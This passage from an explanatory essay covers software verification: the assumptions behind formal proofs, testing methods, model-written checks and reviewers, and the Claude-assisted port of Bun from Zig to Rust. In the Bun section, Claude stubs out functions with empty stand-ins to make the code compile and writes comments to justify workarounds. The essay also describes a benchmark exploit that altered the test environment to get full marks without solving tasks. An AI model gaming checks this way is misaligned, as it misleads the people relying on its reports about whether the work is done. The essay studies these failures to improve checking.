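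DeepMind's proofs cover only a small program for one-to-one messaging built from Signal's library, not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). The exclusions listed in *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* include group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

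### What a proof takes for granted

Every proof about software starts from assumptions about things outside the software. For a program in an ordinary language, the proof usually assumes that the compiler, the operating system and the processor work correctly. If one of these assumptions is false, the program can fail even though the proof is valid and the specification is exactly what the user wanted.

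The best evidence that proofs work in practice comes from the C compiler CompCert, whose main stages have a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the original. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, with some in every compiler they tested.

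Researchers who tested CompCert found bugs only in the parts without a proof. They used about six years of processor time and found no wrong translation in its proved stages, where other compilers had many errors. One bug occurred because CompCert's description of a processor, which the proof assumed was correct, left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, the compiler sometimes produced an instruction that didn't exist.

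In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Although each system had machine-checked proofs, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and the disk | 11 |
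| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The proved protocols | 0 |

Both studies found faults around the proved code but none in it. A distributed system has many more assumptions that can turn out false than a compiler does, because it constantly deals with lost messages, full disks and restarts, while a compiler reads a file and writes a file. Knowing where the assumptions are also helps testers. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that tests only the places where the proved code relies on these assumptions, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

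A more recent bug hunt showed the same pattern. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, an AI agent searched lean-zip for bugs without being told that it had been verified. In about 106 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code, but it found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program by listing the size of its contents as several exabytes. The code that reads this size had no proofs.

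The other bug was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses to obtain memory. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests *n* + 24. Computers usually hold such numbers in 64 bits, so the largest possible value is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and counting past it restarts at zero. With *n* at that maximum, the runtime requests only 23 bytes, and the program writes past the end of them. No proof about lean-zip could have exposed this bug, because all such proofs assume that the runtime works.

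Some developers state such assumptions openly. Gerwin Klein, Kevin Elphinstone and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that 8,700 lines of C at the core of an operating system do what their specification requires. The proof took around 20 person-years. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so it no longer depended on the compiler.

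Other projects, including the 123-library and Signal proofs, now start from compiled code. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes this as a way to avoid relying on bug-free compilers. The proof then depends instead on a mathematical description of the processor, which must also be correct.

A formal proof may concern only a copy of the program. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to restate a piece of software in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that a proof about the Lean version doesn't show that the original is correct. If Claude left something out of the restatement, a theorem proved about the copy could be false of the software people run.

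### Can any proof cover a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that assumptions of this kind can never be removed. A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The premises about an abstract machine are true by definition, because somebody has stipulated what each instruction does. But the premise that a physical chip will add two numbers is a claim about the world, which evidence can make very probable but no proof can establish.

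Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Six years later, Intel's Pentium chips were found to divide some numbers wrongly because a table was missing entries. A program that used division could have given wrong results on those chips even if it had a correct proof.

The article made many computer scientists angry. Ten of them signed a letter to the journal calling it irresponsible and dangerous. They argued that it attacked a claim nobody in the field made, since researchers already knew that their proofs were about models. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic in *Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality* (1989), because the public did not always hear what specialists understood in private. The logician Jon Barwise saw the issue as a familiar one in applied mathematics.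 Engineers use an idealised bridge to calculate whether a real one will stand, and the calculation is still considered worth doing.

Fetzer's logical point seems right, and none of these replies refutes it. It applies equally to testing, since passing a test today doesn't prove that the same chip will work tomorrow. A proof also removes one large source of error. Once a program has been proved correct, it can fail only if a premise is false or the proof was checked incorrectly.

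The value of a formal proof depends on how well its premises have been tested. The premise that an add instruction adds correctly is well tested, because billions of processors run add instructions every second and people soon notice a fault in a popular chip. But few people have tested whether a particular robot can lift everything on a list.

Suppose a verifier uses a world model in which `pick(x)` has the precondition

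InRoom(*x*) ∧ HandEmpty ∧ Liftable(*x*),

where ∧ means "and". The world model also lists the building as liftable, as Robo-Instruct's simulator in effect did when it treated the building as an ordinary object. The robot starts with an empty hand and runs the short program that picks up a building if there is one in the room.

A proof checker will accept a three-line proof that the precondition of `pick` holds in every run. If the robot reaches the `pick` command, the building is in the room, because the program has just checked. The hand is empty, because the robot hasn't picked anything up. According to the world model, the building is liftable.

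A formal proof is better than 100 simulated runs in one respect, because it also has to cover rare cases that the runs would probably miss. But it doesn't show that its assumptions are true. For example, a valid theorem that assumes a robot can lift buildings is useless in practice because real robots can't lift them.

A different premise might help here, though better proofs would not. Suppose the program raises the robot's arm slowly and lets go if a wrist sensor measures a load above 2 kg. A developer could then prove that the robot never keeps lifting anything heavier than that, however the program classifies the object. That theorem depends on the sensor and motors, which engineers can calibrate, rather than on a list of everything the robot might encounter. The robot still couldn't do what was asked, but it would stop and could report that the building hadn't moved.

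## Can stronger tests or model reviewers close the gap?

Most programs will never have a formal proof, but developers can reduce false acceptances by using stronger tests or asking another model to review the code. How much this helps depends on whether the new check makes different mistakes from the program's author, and on how many correct programs it rejects.

### Four ways to catch more faults

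In property-based testing, a developer states a property that every output must have, and a tool generates the inputs. For a sorting function, the property is that the output is in order and contains exactly the same elements as the input, including duplicates. The tool runs the function on many random lists and reports any whose output breaks the property, usually after reducing them to a short case such as [0, 0].

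Randomly generated inputs can catch the fault in the function that drops repeats, which passed on [2, 1], [5, 3, 9] and the empty list. If the tool makes lists of ten numbers between 1 and 100, about 37% of them contain a repeat, so 20 lists expose the fault 99.99% of the time. If it draws the ten numbers from all 64-bit values, repeats are so rare that even a million lists would almost certainly miss the fault.

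Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. Suppose the shop's old shipping function charges nothing for an order of 50 and the new one charges 5. Comparing them on every whole-number total up to 100 reveals the difference without anyone having to write down the expected charges. The difference shows that at least one function is wrong, but not which one. If both functions charge 5, the comparison finds no difference at that total, even if that charge is wrong.

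Metamorphic testing, which checks a known relation between outputs, needs only one program. For example, every result of a shop's search for "red shoes" should also appear in a search for "shoes". If the program looks for either word instead of both, the first search will also return red hats.

Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, can show a tester which tests are missing. In the sorting function from the last section, suppose `i = i + 1` becomes `i = i + 2`, so the function skips every other position when looking for where to insert a number. The faulty version still sorts [2, 1], [5, 3, 9] and the empty list correctly, so a tester who sees it pass those tests knows to add a list such as [1, 3, 2], which it sorts incorrectly. But changing `<=` to `<` in the same function never affects the output, because equal whole numbers are interchangeable.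 No test can detect that change, so somebody has to decide which undetected changes matter.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a similar way to test the official checks of several benchmarks for AI agents. They considered the checks of DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the strongest they examined. When they removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks on 36 of 106 tasks.

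The checks for τ²-bench, where agents handle customers' requests to an airline or a bank, were weaker. On 23 of 146 tasks, an agent that did nothing got full marks. On another 33, the checks rejected the agent that did nothing, but they accepted at least one near miss, such as a run with one step missing. On those 33 tasks, they caught an average of only 53% of the near misses.

### Checking one answer at a time

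Metamorphic tests can also show which of a program's answers to trust. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, studied simulators that language models write from a business process's description and records. Users run these simulators to estimate what would have happened under different conditions. The usual check is whether the simulator reproduces the recorded history.

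In one set of records, every loan applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. A model wrote a simulator that ignored the recorded times and always used one day. The simulator reproduced the history perfectly, but it still used one day when simulating what would have happened if an applicant had finished in one second.

The researchers built a tool called Vouch to catch such errors. Vouch turns the question into a precise change to the records, such as a new time for one applicant, and confirms that the simulator reproduces the history. It then tests the same kind of change elsewhere, for example by adding an hour to another applicant's form. In any correct simulator, this must change that applicant's results but nothing earlier. The faulty simulator's results stay the same, so Vouch withholds the answer. It releases an answer only if at least one relevant test passed and none failed.

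Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested Vouch on 62 simulators written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, covering manufacturing, IT operations, loans and a pharmacy. The simulators gave 6,352 answers, and 277 were wrong. The last column of the table is partly calculated from published percentages, and 277 appears there too by coincidence.

| What an answer had to pass | Wrong answers trusted, out of 277 | Correct answers declined, out of 6,075 |
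|---|---|---|
| Only the check built into the software that generated the simulator | 277 | 0 |
| The simulator reproduces the history | 207 | 277 |
| The answer matches one from a model that read the rules and records | 33 | About 1,400 |
| Vouch | 5 | 430 |

Vouch removed 97.6% of the wrong answers that had passed the history check. It still trusted 80.1% of all simulator-question pairs, a total that includes pairs where the simulator gave no answer. It declined 7.1% of the correct answers, but the history check alone would have declined most of those.

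Most of the improvement came from choosing tests to suit the question. When the researchers tested randomly chosen kinds of change instead, 205 wrong answers got through, almost as many as with the history check alone. Most of the wrong answers were to questions about changing the probability that a case takes a given route. Those probabilities never varied in the records, so reproducing the records couldn't test the effect of changing them.

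The results also depend on where the errors were. Of the 207 wrong answers that passed the history check, 202 came from one of the three systems used to generate simulators. In manufacturing, every answer was correct, so Vouch had nothing to remove. The researchers also had to write tests by hand for each kind of change.

When the researchers changed the rules by adding one worker to a team, every simulator failed to reproduce the new history, so Vouch released no answers. A check that required agreement with a model that had read the new rules still released answers to 47.4% of the questions, all of them correct.

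### When different authors make the same mistake

Comparing two programs works best if they fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs do so. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million inputs.

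Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different people made mistakes on the same ones.

Even a modest overlap in failures makes agreement between programs much weaker evidence of correctness. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. If they share a tenth of their failures, both fail on about one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

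Language models may make the same mistakes more often than people do, because they learn from much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared the errors of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure comes from multiple-choice questions, so it may not apply to code.

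The loan simulators are an example in code. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues asked when one loan application would have finished if the chances of taking each route had been different. Six simulators, built separately by Haiku and Sonnet, all gave the recorded time of 47,253 seconds. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds, so a vote among the six would have been unanimous and wrong. Both models wrote their simulators with guidance from the same software, which may partly explain why the results matched.

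The same problem arises when one model writes a program and another writes its tests, because both may misread the request in the same way. Agreement between the models is still some evidence that the program is correct, since requiring it removed 88% of the wrong answers in the table above. But it's weaker evidence than it would be if the models made mistakes independently, and a developer who sees only that they agree can't tell how much weaker.

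### Tests written by models

Veritas is a system that directs a model to write a check for a task that no one has attempted yet. The model gets the task and its starting files but no reference solution. Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with general-purpose coding tools, all running the same model, GLM-5.2. They tested each system's checks on results they already knew to be right or wrong.

The table gives the error rates on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where agents work from a computer's command line. A missing verdict counts as an error.

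| Tool that wrote the checks | Reference solutions rejected | Do-nothing attempts accepted | Cut or damaged solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 55% | 3% | 11% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's additions | 48% | 0% | 6% |
| Codex alone | 64% | 6% | 9% |
| Claude Code alone | 58% | 18% | 21% |

The best of these checks are fairly good at rejecting wrong solutions, but they also reject about half of the correct ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts, 600 of them correct, and a check matches Veritas's rates by rejecting 55% of correct attempts and accepting 11% of wrong ones. Then 270 correct attempts and 44 wrong ones pass, so a passing attempt has an 86% chance of being correct. But 330 correct attempts and 356 wrong ones fail, so nearly half of the rejected attempts were correct. Zhang and colleagues built most of their test cases by damaging reference solutions, and real attempts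 may be harder to judge.

Some checks reject correct work because the model writing them guesses the right answer. In one task, an agent must find the positions in six protein sequences that have an unnamed feature, using 11 examples. Two models, working through their own companies' tools, invented rules from the examples and required an exact match. Both checks rejected the reference solution. With Veritas, the same models checked only that the answer had the right form and named the right kind of amino acid. Those checks accepted the reference solution, but they would also accept the wrong positions if they contained that amino acid. If whoever writes a check doesn't know the answer, making the check stricter can mostly add false rejections.

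A check can sometimes create a case whose answer is known. Another task asks for a program that locates damage on a metal plate from sensor signals. The starting files include a placeholder that always returns the centre of the plate. One generated check accepted the placeholder because it required only that the answer be somewhere on the plate. Veritas's check simulated damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each, so it rejected the placeholder, which was 5.7 cm off.

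Adding conditions can also make a check worse. Veritas gives the model nine principles for writing checks, including one to accept correct work that differs in form from the expected solution. Without these principles, the model wrote more conditions for τ²-bench, and its checks rejected more correct runs. Agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

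### Models that read the code

A model can also review a program directly, without anyone writing a test. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 judge each of their simulators as a whole. It accepted 160 of the 277 wrong answers (58%) and declined about 23% of the correct ones.

Haiku did much better when it was also given the question and the answer. On a sample of 2,028 answers, it trusted 85.7%, and only ten of those were wrong. When set to trust as many answers as Vouch did, it accepted 20 wrong ones, compared with Vouch's three. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, trusted 94.1% of a sample of 101 answers, and none of those it trusted were wrong. But at most four answers in that sample were wrong, so the result doesn't show how often Sonnet would miss a mistake.

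A reviewer that can run a program may not do so. In another version of the experiment, Haiku could run each simulator on any input before deciding, but it did so for only 41.8% of its cases and judged the rest by reading.

A reviewer may also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of how well agents use online tools, uses one model to grade the answers to all 500 tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave this model the same input twice, its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allow numbers to be up to 5% off, yet it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40.

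Model reviewers are more useful when they have to produce evidence. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent look for faults in the checks of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. It reported 723 faults, but only 158 survived a second agent's attempts to refute them. The researchers then ran counterexamples for 70. They confirmed 36 faults and refuted two. The other 32 runs were inconclusive, mostly because the reference solution didn't get full marks on their machines. One check with a confirmed fault gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

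A counterexample is valuable because anyone can check it by running the program, regardless of who found it. If a model flags an order of 50 as wrongly charged, for example, the developer can run the program on that order. A reviewer's approval can't be checked this way because it doesn't identify an input to try.

### A port of half a million lines

Bun, a widely used program for building and running JavaScript software, was until recently about 535,000 lines of Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, supervised the work and chose Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so Sumner has an interest in the project's success.

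A port is an unusually good case for automatic checking, because the new program should mostly behave like the old one. Bun also had a large test suite written in TypeScript, which worked equally well for both versions. On Linux, the suite made almost 1.4 million checks.

Sumner used other checks too. The compiler at first reported about 16,000 errors, which Claude fixed. Two separate Claude reviewers examined each change. They saw only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught serious errors in code that had compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read parts of the code and confirmed that no tests were being skipped.

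Claude sometimes met a goal without doing the work. When Sumner asked it to make the code compile, it replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, and Sumner told the reviewers to reject these.

By 14 May 2026 the whole suite passed on all six versions of Bun for different operating systems and processors, and Sumner merged the new code. By 8 July, developers had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are things that had worked before the port and then stopped working. Sumner describes four:

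- Rust removes certain debugging checks from the version that users run. One of these contained a necessary step, so live updating of web pages sometimes broke.
- Bun crashed on some text files with an odd number of bytes, where the old version had ignored the last byte.
- A placeholder of 64 where the old code used 2,048 cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that.
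- A mix-up over colour codes made Bun print the package name "oxfmt" as "oxfmtr".

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Such errors are probably hard for a reviewer to see when comparing the two versions line by line. The file-name limit would appear only in a test with more than 270,272 names.

New kinds of checks kept finding faults after the merge. Automatic tools fed Bun's parsers 100 billion inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. The weekly change summary *2026 W20* (2026) records that work to add Miri, a tool that detects invalid memory use in Rust, also fixed a serious error in one of Bun's data structures.

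After the merge, Sumner made the port available to early users as a preview rather than a full release. Anthropic's Claude Code ran on the port from 17 June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code. Prisma, which hosts TypeScript programs for customers, also adopted the preview after testing it. The old version had leaked memory and failed to recover its database connections after a pause, and the port fixed both problems.

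The stable version came out on 20 August. Two weeks later, Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed fixes for 202 issues and described at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and a common way of deleting a folder failed.

The port may not have caused these faults. Sumner and four other developers report in *Bun 1.4* (2026) that the release also fixed over 2,900 issues and rewrote the parts that handle web traffic. Whatever the cause, the faults reached users despite the large test suite and three months of previews.

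In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen criticises the repeated delays before the release and notes that Bun had over 5,000 proposed changes waiting. Delays and a long queue don't show how many errors the code contains. The port also brought improvements, and Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the port fixes. The tests and reviewers helped one engineer produce a working port very quickly, but passing every test did not mean that nothing had broken.

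### Using a pass in practice

Failing a check shows that a program is wrong only if the check is necessary, so before rejecting a program, a developer should run the check on one known to be correct. On 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, the reference solution failed the official tests on Zhang and colleagues' machines, probably because of the set-up. An agent's failure on those tasks would not have shown whether its work was correct.

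Whoever writes a check also needs to try it on wrong programs, as Dan did with repairs to robot software. For the shipping function, these could include one that always returns zero and one that uses > instead of >=. The wrong programs should contain mistakes like those models make, since rejecting an empty program is easy. The trial should also include a correct function written differently from the reference, because a check that accepts only the reference is useless.

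A check that rejects all 30 wrong programs in a small trial could still accept up to about 10% of similar wrong programs, by the rule of three.

Developers should keep some checks where the program's author can't see or change them. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that, like the script that printed "PASSED", relied on a test environment the agent could alter. It got full marks on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. Hidden tests also no longer provide an independent check once a model revises its program in response to them.

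How much human review a program needs depends on the harm it could do. For the shop, a staged release may be enough, because it can refund customers who are charged the wrong amount. Suppose it takes 100,000 orders a day and sends 1% of them through the new shipping function. After three days and 3,000 orders without an error, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If one order in 2,000 comes to exactly 50, there is a 78% chance that at least one of those 3,000 did. Customers may not notice an extra charge of 5, so the shop should also run the old function on the same orders and compare the results.

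Trial runs are riskier for a robot that lifts heavy things near people, because its first failure might injure someone. An engineer should check the assumptions about weight and force before the program runs. The first runs should be slow, with nobody within reach and a person ready to stop the robot.
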